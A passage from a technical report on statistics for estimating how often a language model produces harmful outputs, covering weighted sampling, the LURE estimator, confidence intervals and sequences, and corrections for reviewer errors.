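Suppose the developer splits the first 1,000 reviews evenly between the score bands, learns the rate in each band exactly, and uses the best split for the other 1,000. The standard error is 0.046 percentage points, compared with 0.049 for an even split throughout and 0.043 for the best split throughout. Even this small gain is optimistic, because in the first 1,000 reviews the developer would find, on average, about 17 harmful outputs in the high band, one in the middle band and 0.05 in the low band, and so would learn almost nothing about the low band's rate.

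A better classifier would help more than better estimates of the rates. If the first 1,000 reviews follow the best split and retraining then moves 126 of the low band's 140 harmful outputs to the high band, the standard error would fall from 0.043 to 0.035 percentage points. But those 1,000 reviews contain only about seven harmful outputs, nearly all from the high and middle bands. Retraining on them will probably improve the classifier at the top of its range, which does little for the estimate. Records from earlier, less safe versions of the model, like those Uesato and colleagues used for their simulated agents, would contain many more failures.

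The reviewed outputs are also a skewed training set. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) found that correcting for this by weighting the training examples helped in linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks. The developer can weight the examples or not without biasing the estimate of p, because the proof holds for any method of retraining.

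### Marchant and Rubinstein's framework

Marchant and Rubinstein developed their framework to evaluate classifiers on very unbalanced data, such as pairs of database records where only a few pairs describe the same product. It covers any measure that is a smooth function of averages, including accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score. A harmful-output rate is the simplest case because it is a single average.

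The algorithm starts with draw probabilities based on existing scores. At each stage it draws a batch with replacement, obtains the labels, stores each label with its weight at that stage, and updates the probabilities. If an item is drawn again, the algorithm reuses the stored label, so only new items use the labeling budget. Marchant and Rubinstein recommend small batches because frequent updates improve efficiency, though small batches limit how many reviewers can work in parallel.

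The method divides the pool into 256 score bands and arranges them in a tree. A statistical model starts from the classifier's scores and revises its estimate for each band as labels arrive. Bands close together in the tree share information, so a positive label in one raises the estimates for its neighbours.

The estimate provably converges to the true value as the number of draws grows if two conditions hold. Every item that could affect the measure must always have a positive chance of selection, and the average squared weight must stay bounded. For the error to approach a normal distribution, the variance of a single draw must also converge to a finite limit, and the bound on the weights must be slightly stricter. In a fixed pool, keeping every draw probability above a fixed positive minimum satisfies the conditions on the weights. These results apply to large numbers of draws. The estimate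 of a plain rate is unbiased for any number of draws, but an estimate of the F1 score is biased in small samples because it is a ratio.

One of Marchant and Rubinstein's formulas needs care when harms are rare. It applies to items whose labels never vary, and for estimating a plain rate it makes the draw probability proportional to pᵢ, the estimated chance of harm. If the pᵢ are calibrated, this is no better than ignoring the scores, as we saw in the argument for the square-root rule. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the formula becomes optimal once the model has learned the true label of every item, but 2,000 reviews from a million prompts are far too few for that. Their formula for uncertain labels makes the draw probability proportional to √pᵢ and is the better choice here, even though the verdicts are fixed.

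They tested the framework on seven pools with existing labels. The numbers of positives below follow from the published sizes and ratios.

| Pool | Items | Negatives per positive | Positives | F1 score of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Google products | 676,267 | 3,381 | 200 | 0.28 |
| Restaurants | 149,747 | 3,328 | 45 | 0.90 |
| DBLP–ACM publications | 53,946 | 2,697 | 20 | 0.95 |
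| Abt–Buy products | 53,753 | 1,075 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Credit card fraud | 85,443 | 580 | 147 | 0.73 |
| Insurance claims | 178,564 | 27 | 6,479 | 0.10 |
| Tweet sentiment | 20,000 | 1 | 10,050 | 0.77 |

With 2,000 labels and 1,000 repeats, their method had the lowest mean squared error for the F1 score, or tied for the lowest, on every pool except DBLP–ACM. On the Abt–Buy pool, random sampling and a score-band method had errors at least ten times as large as those of the methods that favoured informative items. Random sampling was competitive where positives were common.

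Updating itself mattered less than these comparisons suggest. Where the initial scores were accurate, fixed draw probabilities did about as well as updated ones. The score-band method assigned labels in proportion to band size, which in the example pool would give a variance less than 3% below that of uniform sampling. The experiments therefore don't show that updating beats Neyman allocation. The F1 score depends only on the true positives and the items the classifier flags. Random sampling estimates such a measure poorly, so the gain for a plain rate could be smaller.

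### Draws without replacement: the LURE estimator

Test sets for language models often contain only a few hundred or a few thousand items, so drawing with replacement would produce many repeats. Farquhar and colleagues derived the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which is unbiased when items are drawn without replacement and the draw probabilities depend on earlier reviews. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) then used LURE to evaluate models with fewer labels.

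Before draw t, the developer knows the outcomes of t − 1 prompts, and only the other N − t + 1 can come up. If the draw picks a prompt with outcome yₜ and draw probability dₜ, an unbiased estimate of p is

(harmful outputs found before draw t)/N + yₜ/(N dₜ).

The first term is the harm already found, and the second estimates the harm among the remaining prompts. A simple average of these estimates over all n draws is unbiased, but it weights the draws unevenly, because harm found early is counted in its own estimate and in every later one. Even with uniform draws, the outcome of draw t gets a weight of 1 + (n − 2t + 1)/N, so earlier reviews count for more than later ones.

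LURE removes this imbalance by averaging the same estimates with unequal weights that depend only on N, n and t. The result is

p̂_LURE = (1/n) Σ vₜyₜ, where vₜ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − t) × [1/((N − t + 1)dₜ) − 1].

The leading 1 is the weight each outcome would have in a plain average. A uniform draw would pick each remaining prompt with probability 1/(N − t + 1), so the fraction inside the brackets is the uniform chance divided by the actual chance. For a prompt with a fifth of the uniform chance, the fraction is 5 and the bracketed term is 4. The factor (N − n)/(N − t) scales this correction. It equals 1 for the last draw and is smaller for earlier draws, because the later estimates already include those draws' outcomes in full. Multiplying vₜ by N/n gives the number of pool prompts that a reviewed prompt stands for.

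If the draws are uniform, dₜ is 1/(N − t + 1), so the term in brackets is zero and every weight is 1. The estimate is then the share of reviewed outputs that are harmful. The weights also equal 1 if the developer reviews the whole pool, because N − n is zero, and the estimate then equals p.

In the pool of four, suppose the first of two draws picks prompt 1 with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The weight is 0.75 for prompt 1 and 1.167 for the others, so the first draw contributes 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.167 = 0.533 on average. The second draw has a weight of 1/(3d₂), so its average contribution is a third of the number of harmful prompts still in the pool. The first draw removes a harmful prompt with probability 0.6, so that number averages 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, which gives 0.467. The mean of 0.533 and 0.467 is 0.5, the true rate. The calculation doesn't use the probabilities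 for the second draw, so the developer can set them however it likes after seeing the first result, provided every remaining harmful prompt has a chance of being drawn.

For 2,000 reviews of the example pool, the scaling factor is always between 0.998 and 1, and LURE is almost identical to Hansen–Hurwitz. The factor makes a difference on small test sets. With 100 labels from a set of 198 questions, it is 0.50 for the first draw.

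Many methods for choosing informative items always take the highest-scoring one, so no other item can be chosen on that draw. Farquhar and colleagues suggest mixing in some uniform draws, which removes the bias this causes.

The estimate can also use the classifier's predictions. The difference estimator required predictions that don't depend on the sampled outcomes. When the classifier is updated during review, the predictions used for a draw may depend on earlier reviews, but not on the review of that draw. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between each prediction and the average prediction, subtracts λ times that difference from the outcome, and applies LURE to the result. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Choosing λ from the reviews introduces a bias that vanishes in large samples. The method was more accurate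 than existing ones on tabular regression and image classification, the only tasks tested.

### Tests on language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found a clear benefit from LURE. They estimated the log loss of versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification tasks, such as classifying sentiment or detecting hate speech. Log loss is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability. They chose which texts to label using a second language model as a guide, with a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt. Earlier methods retrained the guide after each label, but Berrada and colleagues kept theirs fixed to save computing.

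Their main comparison covered four datasets, four set-ups of Llama 2 and budgets of up to 400 labels. The median reduction in squared error relative to random sampling was 32%, and random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match it. A guide with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. The main failure, on a set of film reviews, came from mislabelled data. They also proposed a bootstrap, a resampling method, to estimate the error from a single run.

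The separate question weights that failed for Liu and colleagues were LURE weights. The models they tested wrote free-form answers to benchmark questions. One version of their guide measured a smaller model's uncertainty about each next word. That uncertainty can be high even when the likely wordings all mean the same thing, so they also tried *semantic entropy*, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. With 100 labels, neither version beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks.

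The five score bands, which also used semantic entropy, saved 22.9% of the labels on average. In a test on one benchmark, the method's split of the labels reduced the mean squared error to 83.7% of that of uniform sampling. Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations reduced it to 82.8%, so almost no further improvement was possible with those bands.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest savings, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. A model answered each version several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure. They began by sampling all values with equal probability, then after each of ten rounds raised the probabilities of values that had appeared in failures. At the end, they mixed the learned distribution with a uniform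 one. They also used draws from the learning rounds in the estimate, which the martingale argument allows if each draw keeps the probability it was sampled with.

The table shows the saving in inferences for an interval of the same width, with 10% uniform sampling in the mix.

| Model and problem | Votes per answer | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1-fold |
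| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156-fold |
| gpt-oss-20b, length of a fish | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | None |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. The median saving at this mix was 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and problem that the paper reports at the highest number of votes. These figures use the sample sizes that turned out best, which a developer would not know in advance.

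*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, included importance-weighted sampling among its baselines. The study estimated the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine datasets, with labels for 1% of each. Either logistic regression or a random forest guided the sampling, and the estimator used either ordinary importance weights or LURE. In 36 comparisons with random sampling, the weighted methods had a lower average error in 13, tied in two and did worse in 21. LURE did worse in 12 of its 18 comparisons. Each average comes from only five runs, and the variation between runs is often as large as the differences between methods. The labelling budgets were also very small. For a dataset of 350 conversations, 1% is three or four labels, too few to train a model to guide the sampling.

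ProEval's own method did much better. It uses other models' results on the same questions to predict the target's score on every question, then updates those predictions as labels arrive. Its main version had a lower error than random sampling on all nine datasets, with errors ranging from 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Even the smallest of these errors is twice the rate in the example pool. The method uses predictions for unlabelled items, so its accuracy depends on the other models being similar to the target. Huang and colleagues found that poorly matched models could increase the error up to 100-fold.

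### Why the savings differ so much

The most that any guide can reduce the error depends on how rare failures are. Wrong answers are common on benchmarks, and in Liu and colleagues' test, even knowing the standard deviation in each score band exactly would have cut the mean squared error by only 17%. In the example pool, where failures are rarer, the best split cuts it by 63%.

The saving depends on how concentrated the failures are as well as how rare they are. The gpt-oss failures in the table are less than a fifth as common as the Gemini failures with 16 votes, but the saving for gpt-oss is far smaller. Going from eight votes to 16 hardly changed Gemini's failure rate on the fruit problem, yet the saving rose from 2.8-fold to 156-fold because the failures became more concentrated. The published statistics imply that, with 16 votes, practically all of them involved multiplying 35 by 43,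 one of the template's 540 possible pairs of numbers. The majority answer to that multiplication was wrong about half the time. Majority voting concentrates failures because it removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones. Kim and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for single outputs, which a developer measuring p has to judge.

A guide can also be wrong about which items are risky, as Liu and colleagues found. Suppose it gives a question a twentieth of the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, and the model under test gets that question wrong. In a sample of 100, this one answer adds about 20 percentage points to a LURE estimate of the error rate. Score bands limit this effect because the question shares its selection probability with everything else in its band. Berrada and colleagues had an easier task than Liu and colleagues because their guide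 predicted a single label instead of a long answer. They also probably had more to gain from finding the texts with the highest losses, because log loss varies greatly between texts.

None of these four language-model studies measured harmful outputs reviewed by experts. Berrada and colleagues used existing labels for short texts, Liu and colleagues used exam-style questions with known answers, and Kim and colleagues checked arithmetic automatically. Some of ProEval's datasets concern safety, but in those the model rated whether content was unsafe, and a failure meant that its rating disagreed with human labels.

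The saving for harmful outputs will depend on how many share a pattern the classifier can recognise. If all 1,000 harmful outputs in the example pool came from 2,000 prompts built on one jailbreak, a classifier that had learned the pattern could send all 2,000 to the experts. The developer would then know exactly how many harmful outputs that jailbreak produced, but would have no reviews left for the other 998,000 prompts.

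## Confidence intervals when few harmful outputs are found

The standard errors given so far for the example pool come from formulas that use the true number of harmful outputs in each score band. A developer doesn't have those numbers and must estimate the standard error from the same reviews that produced the rate. If reviewers find no harmful outputs in the low band, the estimated standard error leaves out the uncertainty that band adds. The reported rate is then a little too low, and its confidence interval is much too narrow.

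### Estimating the variance from one sample

With replacement, each of the n draws is a separate estimate of the rate. A draw that picks prompt i contributes yᵢ/(N dᵢ), and the spread of these contributions around their mean gives the Hansen–Hurwitz variance estimate:

V̂_HH = Σ (yᵢ/(N dᵢ) − p̂)² / (n(n − 1)).

This variance estimate is unbiased. For rare harms, nearly all of the estimated variance comes from the harmful outputs in the sample. Each one adds roughly the square of its contribution to the estimated rate, so an output that adds 0.018 percentage points to the rate adds about 0.018² to the variance.

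Samples of fixed size without repeats need the *joint inclusion probability* πᵢⱼ, the chance that prompts i and j both end up in the sample. Sen, and separately Yates and Grundy, published the standard formula in 1953:

V̂_SYG = (1/N²) Σ [(πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ)/πᵢⱼ] × (yᵢ/πᵢ − yⱼ/πⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of reviewed prompts. Dividing by πᵢⱼ corrects for the chance of seeing the pair, just as dividing by πᵢ does for a single prompt. The formula is unbiased if every pair in the pool has some chance of appearing together.

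That guarantees little for a single sample. For example, take the pool of four prompts, where the first and last produce harmful outputs. Suppose the developer uses conditional Poisson sampling to pick exactly two prompts, with inclusion probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Sample | Chance | Estimated rate | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1 and 4 | 0.267 | 0.9375 | 0.020 |
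| Prompt 1 and a harmless prompt | 0.533 | 0.3125 | 0.020 |
| Prompt 4 and a harmless prompt | 0.133 | 0.625 | 0.547 |
| Both harmless prompts | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated variances average 0.089, the true value. But 80% of samples give less than a quarter of that, and another 7% give zero.

Joint probabilities are also a lot of work to compute, since a million prompts form 500 billion pairs. Skalnes and Oberst rely on a large-sample formula that needs only the individual inclusion probabilities. Score bands make the problem disappear, because the Sen–Yates–Grundy estimate then simplifies to

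Σ (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/(nₕ − 1),

where p̂ₕ is the harmful share that reviewers found in band h. Every band needs at least two reviews.

Instead of using a formula, the developer can estimate the standard error with the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples, with replacement, from the reviewed outputs, recalculating the rate for each, and taking the standard deviation of the results. In a banded sample, the developer resamples within each band. Dobi and colleagues bootstrap each day's draws at Pinterest because a few heavily weighted items can make the usual formula unreliable, and they flag days when a handful of such items dominates the estimate. Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted losses from a single run of the LURE estimator 1,000 times. They have no proof that the method converges, because standard bootstrap theory assumes independent observations and theirs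 are dependent.

If all 100 low-band outputs are harmless, every bootstrap resample of them is harmless too, so the bootstrap can't account for harmful outputs that the sample missed.

### Too narrow in 98.5% of samples

Splitting the reviews into 1,400 for the high band, 500 for the middle and 100 for the low finds more harmful outputs than any other plan considered so far for the example pool, about 72 on average. In 98.5% of samples, none of them comes from the low band. A typical sample has 70 harmful outputs from the high band, each representing about seven prompts, and two from the middle band, each representing 180. It gives an estimate of about 0.086%. The formula for score bands puts the standard error at about 0.026 percentage points, but the true standard error is 0.115 percentage points.

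In the other 1.5% of samples, a harmful output is found in the low band. It represents 9,000 prompts and adds 0.9 percentage points, which raises the estimate to about 1% and the reported standard error to about 0.9 points. The variance estimate is correct on average, but no sample gives a standard error close to the true one.

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its actual coverage in the example pool is as follows.

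| Plan | Average harmful finds | True standard error (percentage points) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 2 | 0.071 | 86% |
| Best split (228, 595, 1,176) | 14 | 0.043 | 85% |
| 1,400, 500, 100 | 72 | 0.115 | 82% |

Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate lie entirely below it. Under uniform sampling, these intervals come from samples with no harmful outputs, for which the formula gives a standard error of zero.

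The last row looks tolerable only because the low band contains few harmful outputs. If the low band contained 1,400 instead of 140, the true rate would be 0.226%, but 86% of samples would still include no harmful outputs from that band and would look like the typical sample above, so coverage would fall to about 16%. Under the best split, coverage would be about 84%, because most samples would include at least one harmful output from the low band.

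Auditors have long had the same difficulty. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) observes that errors in financial and election audits are usually zero or small but can be large, which can make approximations based on a standard distribution very inaccurate.

Published tests of coverage mostly concern easier problems than estimating the rate of rare harms. Skalnes and Oberst repeated each of 14 experiments 5,000 times at five budgets between 100 and 1,000 labels, aiming for 90% coverage. With conditional Poisson sampling, average coverage was between 87.7% and 89.9% in 13 experiments and 86.4% in the other, which estimated an odds ratio using predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. Most of the other experiments estimated approval ratings, average incomes or simulated means, where nearly every label adds information, whereas in a sample of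 rare harms most of the information comes from a few outputs.

Berrada and colleagues report two coverage figures for their bootstrap intervals, which also aim for 95%. The introduction gives 88%, and the results section gives around 94% for a strong majority of runs once there are at least 100 labels. Both figures measure how often the interval contained the mean squared error of the estimate, not how often an interval for the model's loss contained the true loss, so a developer can't use either as the coverage of an interval for a harmful-output rate.

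### Effective sample size

Kish's *effective sample size*, which Pinterest monitors to detect extreme weights, is meant to be the number of equally weighted reviews that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

n_eff equals the number of reviews when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, which is false when a classifier has given most harmful outputs small weights.

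| Plan | Kish's effective sample size | Uniform reviews with the same true precision |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Best split | 1,420 | 5,500 |
| Even split | 815 | 4,100 |
| 1,400, 500, 100 | 123 | 750 |

The best split has a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling by Kish's measure, although its variance is lower by a factor of 2.7. This affects planning because Dobi and colleagues suggest approximating the half-width of a 95% interval as 1.96 × √(rate/effective sample size). For the best split, that gives 0.16 percentage points, about twice the 0.08 calculated from the true standard error.

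Because Kish's measure ignores the outcomes, Dobi and colleagues also track the number of harmful outputs in each sample. That number can also mislead, because some harmful outputs carry much more weight than others. Applying Kish's formula to the harmful outputs alone accounts for this. For the typical sample with 72 harmful outputs, the result is about 11, since the two from the middle band provide 42% of the estimate and nearly all of its estimated variance. One over the square root of 11 is about 30%, which matches the reported standard error of 0.026 on an estimate of 0.086. If the sample also had one harmful output from the low band, the result would drop to 1.2. A result that low means the estimate depends almost entirely on one output. No calculation on the harmful outputs found can reveal harm in a band where none were found.

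A developer might instead use the estimated variance to calculate how many uniform reviews would give the same standard error. For the typical sample, this gives about 12,700 reviews, when the true figure is 750.

### Ceilings on the harm that reviewers did not find

Under the best split, reviewers check 1,176 low-band outputs, and in about 83% of samples they find no harm. The estimate then counts the low band as zero, which is only 0.014 percentage points too low. That error is small for tracking a trend, but the estimate does not provide a guaranteed upper limit. To state that the rate is below some limit, a developer needs to know how much harm the low band could contain without reviewers finding any.

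Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give the hypergeometric formula for the number of finds in a random sample without repeats. If a band of Nₕ prompts contains K harmful outputs, the chance that n reviews find none is

C(Nₕ − K, n) / C(Nₕ, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The 95% ceiling is the largest K for which this chance is at least 5%. For 1,176 clean reviews of the low band, it is about 2,290 harmful outputs, or 0.23 percentage points of the pool rate. The rule of three gives almost the same answer. The band really contains 140.

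A better formula can't lower this upper bound. If the low band contained 2,200 harmful outputs, 5.6% of samples would contain none of them, so any method that ruled out 2,200 after every sample with no harmful outputs would be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) proves a more general lower bound on the width of valid intervals, for uniform samples without repeats and very high confidence levels.

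Even if the low band contained no harmful outputs, the developer would have to review about 27,000 outputs from it, more than 13 times the whole budget, to bring the upper confidence limit on its contribution below 0.01 percentage points. In the example pool, the band's true contribution is 0.014 points, so the developer would find about four harmful outputs in that many reviews.

This calculation doesn't use the classifier's accuracy. Excellent results on earlier test data may be good reason to believe that the low band is nearly free of harm, but a ceiling based on that belief depends on the classifier working equally well on the new outputs.

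The developer can get a ceiling for the whole pool by calculating one for each band and adding them up. If each band's ceiling has 98.3% confidence, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the three is too low. A typical sample under the best split gives these figures, in percentage points of the pool rate.

| Score band | Harmful finds | Estimated contribution | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 of 228 | 0.048 | 0.09 |
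| Middle | 2 of 595 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| Low | 0 of 1,176 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Whole pool | 13 of 1,999 | 0.078 | 0.52 |

The ceiling is more than six times the estimate, and the band with no finds accounts for most of it.

Adding the bands' separate upper limits gives a valid limit for the pool rate, but a higher one than necessary, because it allows for the worst case in every band at once. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark that gives a tighter limit. For each possible pool rate, it considers every combination of band rates that would produce that rate, and rejects the rate only if the combined evidence from all the bands rules out every combination. When the sample contains no harmful outputs, adding separate limits under the best split gives an upper limit of 0.39%, while testing the bands jointly gives 0.23%. The joint limit is lower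 because the combination most likely to produce such a sample puts all the harmful outputs in the low band.

If 2,000 uniformly sampled reviews are all clean, the ceiling is even lower, at 0.15%. The split that minimizes the standard error therefore does not minimize the ceiling. It gives the low band fewer reviews because the classifier suggests there is little harm there, but the ceiling has to hold even if the classifier is wrong. When the sample is clean, the ceiling depends on the band with the largest weight, and equal weights make that weight as small as possible. Under the 1,400, 500 and 100 split, the low band has only 100 clean reviews and could add 2.7 percentage points by itself.

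Some simple guaranteed intervals are too wide to use here. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmark scores, constructs one for banded samples using Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the largest and smallest possible outcomes. Adapted to yes-or-no outcomes, its half-width is √(ln(2/α)/(2n_eff)), where α is the permitted chance of error and n_eff is Kish's effective sample size. For the best split, the half-width is 3.6 percentage points, 36 times the true rate. Exact ceilings are much lower because they account for reviewers finding almost no harm.

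### Intervals that allow early stopping

Expert reviews arrive over days or weeks, and a developer will be tempted to keep checking the interval and stop once the result looks good enough. Ordinary intervals don't account for this. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the developer reviews random outputs, recalculating the 95% upper confidence bound after each one and stopping when it falls to 0.1%. The bound reaches that level after about 3,000 reviews with no harmful outputs, 4,740 with one, 6,300 with two or 7,750 with three. At each of these points, the chance of a bound that low is 5%. A developer who is willing to stop at any of the four has about an 11% chance of wrongly announcing a rate below 0.1%.

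A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The developer can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the last interval is still valid. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas built such sequences for uniform samples without repeats. In their example of 650 green balls and 350 red ones, 61 draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that green is more common.

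For yes-or-no outcomes, their method starts with a guess that assigns a probability to each possible number of harmful outputs. After each review, it updates these probabilities and rules out any number whose probability has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value. The 95% guarantee holds even if the initial guess is poor, but the interval's width depends on that guess. After 1,176 reviews of the low band with no harmful outputs found, the ceiling is 0.77 percentage points if the initial guess gives every number the same probability. It is 0.29 if the guess is centred on a rate of about one in 1,000, which is fairly close to the 0.23 a developer could get by fixing the number of reviews in advance.

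Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extended confidence sequences to unequal selection probabilities that can change after every review. Their method imagines a gambler who starts with $1 for each candidate rate m and bets against it. In the terms of the example pool, the gambler's wealth after review t is

Wₜ(m) = Wₜ₋₁(m) × [1 + λₜ(Zₜ − μₜ)].

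Here Zₜ is yₜ/(N qₜ), where qₜ is the chance that draw t would pick that prompt. μₜ is m − (harm already found)/N, which is the expected value of Zₜ if m is the true rate. The gambler chooses the stake λₜ before seeing the outcome. If m is the true rate, every bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The confidence sequence consists of the values of m for which the wealth has not reached $20.

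To rule out high rates, the gambler bets that outputs will be harmless and loses money when one is harmful. The loss is greatest for the prompt least likely to be drawn, which has the smallest qₜ, and the stake must be small enough that even this loss can't exceed the current wealth. If the gambler always stakes the maximum and no harmful outputs are found, rates above about 3/n times the largest possible Zₜ are ruled out. Under uniform draws the largest Zₜ is 1, which gives the rule of three. If the draw probabilities follow the best split, it is 1.53 and the ceiling is 0.23%, the same as the joint ceiling for a clean banded sample. But a gambler who always stakes the maximum loses everything on the first harmful output from the low band, so practical methods use smaller stakes, which give wider intervals.

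Shekhar and colleagues designed their method to estimate what fraction of the total value in a set of accounts is misstated when some transactions are much larger than others. They tested it on simulated accounts in which large transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones, and stopped auditing when the 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide. Picking transactions in proportion to their value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four settings shown, and reached that width with far fewer audits. When a score was available that was within 10% of each transaction's true misstated fraction, picking in proportion to value times score reduced the number of audits further.

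That last result doesn't carry over to harmful outputs. The method needs a known limit on the ratio between the truth and the score, and for yes-or-no outcomes the only safe limit comes from a floor on the selection probabilities. For scores of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues use a correction similar to the difference estimator and adjust its strength based on how closely scores and outcomes have matched so far. This correction made many audits unnecessary when scores and outcomes were closely related and had little effect otherwise. Their target interval width is also 50 times the rate in the example pool. They do show how to update the gambler's wealth after a batch of reviews, which solves a practical problem for review teams.

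*CELEUS* (2026) applies the betting method to language-model evaluation. It samples from a fixed pool without repeats, sets a minimum selection probability, and uses a cheap model's predictions for the unreviewed items. It needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than the comparison methods to reach its target precision. The paper also shows that an earlier method, Cer-Eval, can lose coverage because it uses the same results to group the items and to calculate the interval.

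*CELEUS* can also widen its interval to cover the population the pool came from. The paper describes this correction as small or even negligible for large pools. But with a million prompts and half of the 5% error allowance assigned to the correction, it adds 0.15 percentage points in each direction, which is more than the rate in the example pool. A developer who wants only the pool's rate can leave the correction out.

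Many adaptive sampling methods still provide intervals only for a sample size fixed in advance. The estimate in *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) is unbiased at every sample size, but its interval is valid only in large samples. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) had to convert two existing methods to the betting approach to compare them at arbitrary stopping times. One was the method by Li and colleagues, which moves between score-based and uniform sampling. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predicted label corrections to decide which records in a fixed dataset to check. It typically needed far fewer checks than other methods that allow early stopping.

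Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied which questions to ask a new model when records from earlier models predict its answers. The confidence interval narrows more slowly when the predictions are inaccurate or when some selection probabilities are very small, because very small probabilities force cautious bets. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling narrowed the interval faster than the adaptive selection rules did. Hsu and Shekhar suggest mixing some uniform sampling into the adaptive rules.

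## Reviewer errors and outputs that vary between runs

The estimators so far assume every expert verdict is correct. Weighting corrects for how outputs were selected for review, but not for the experts' mistakes. If an expert labels a harmless output harmful, the estimator counts it at its full weight, just as it would an output that is actually harmful.

### How reviewer errors enter the estimate

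Let r be the reviewers' *sensitivity*, the share of harmful outputs that they call harmful, and f their *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless outputs that they call harmful. With correct weights, the estimate then averages

m = rp + f(1 − p)

instead of p. In the example pool, reviewers who catch every harmful output but have a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add 999 false harms to the 1,000 real ones. The measured rate m would be 0.2%, twice the true rate. If the reviewers also missed one harmful output in ten, m would only fall to 0.19%.

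It takes very few mistakes to double the rate. The table shows the average results under the best split.

| Score band | Reviews | Weight | Real harmful finds | False positives | Prompts added by false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 228 | 44 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Middle | 595 | 151 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 90 |
| Low | 1,176 | 765 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 900 |

Two wrong verdicts in 2,000 account for half of the estimate. Each mistake in the low band counts as 765 prompts, and about 87% of the harmful verdicts there would be wrong. The standard error rises from 0.043 to 0.094 percentage points, compared with 0.100 for a uniform sample judged by the same reviewers. Score-based sampling therefore loses nearly all its advantage over uniform sampling, because false positives are about as frequent in the low band as anywhere else.

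Dobi and colleagues give the relative error of the measured rate as roughly f/p − (1 − r + f), where p is the true rate, r is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. Missed harms can lower the estimate by no more than the share missed, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the true rate falls. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 1%. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

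Pinterest's tests suggest that 0.1% is a demanding standard. The company checked trained reviewers and language models against policy specialists' verdicts, and published the results as differences from a single reviewer's. In one policy area, a majority vote of three reviewers lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points, and a majority vote of three language models lowered it by 2.7. The single reviewer's false-positive rate must therefore have been at least 2.7%. The test set probably contained more borderline material than ordinary traffic does, so this figure may not apply to a whole pool. If it did apply to the example pool, there would be 27 false positives for every real harm.

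### Subtracting the errors

Solving the formula for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (m − f)/(r − f).

With m at 0.19%, f at 0.1% and r at 90%, this gives the true rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for language-model judges and estimates r and f from a human-labeled calibration set.

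Estimating r and f adds variance. If the developer estimates them on separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(m̂) + p² Var(r̂) + (1 − p)² Var(f̂)] / (r − f)².

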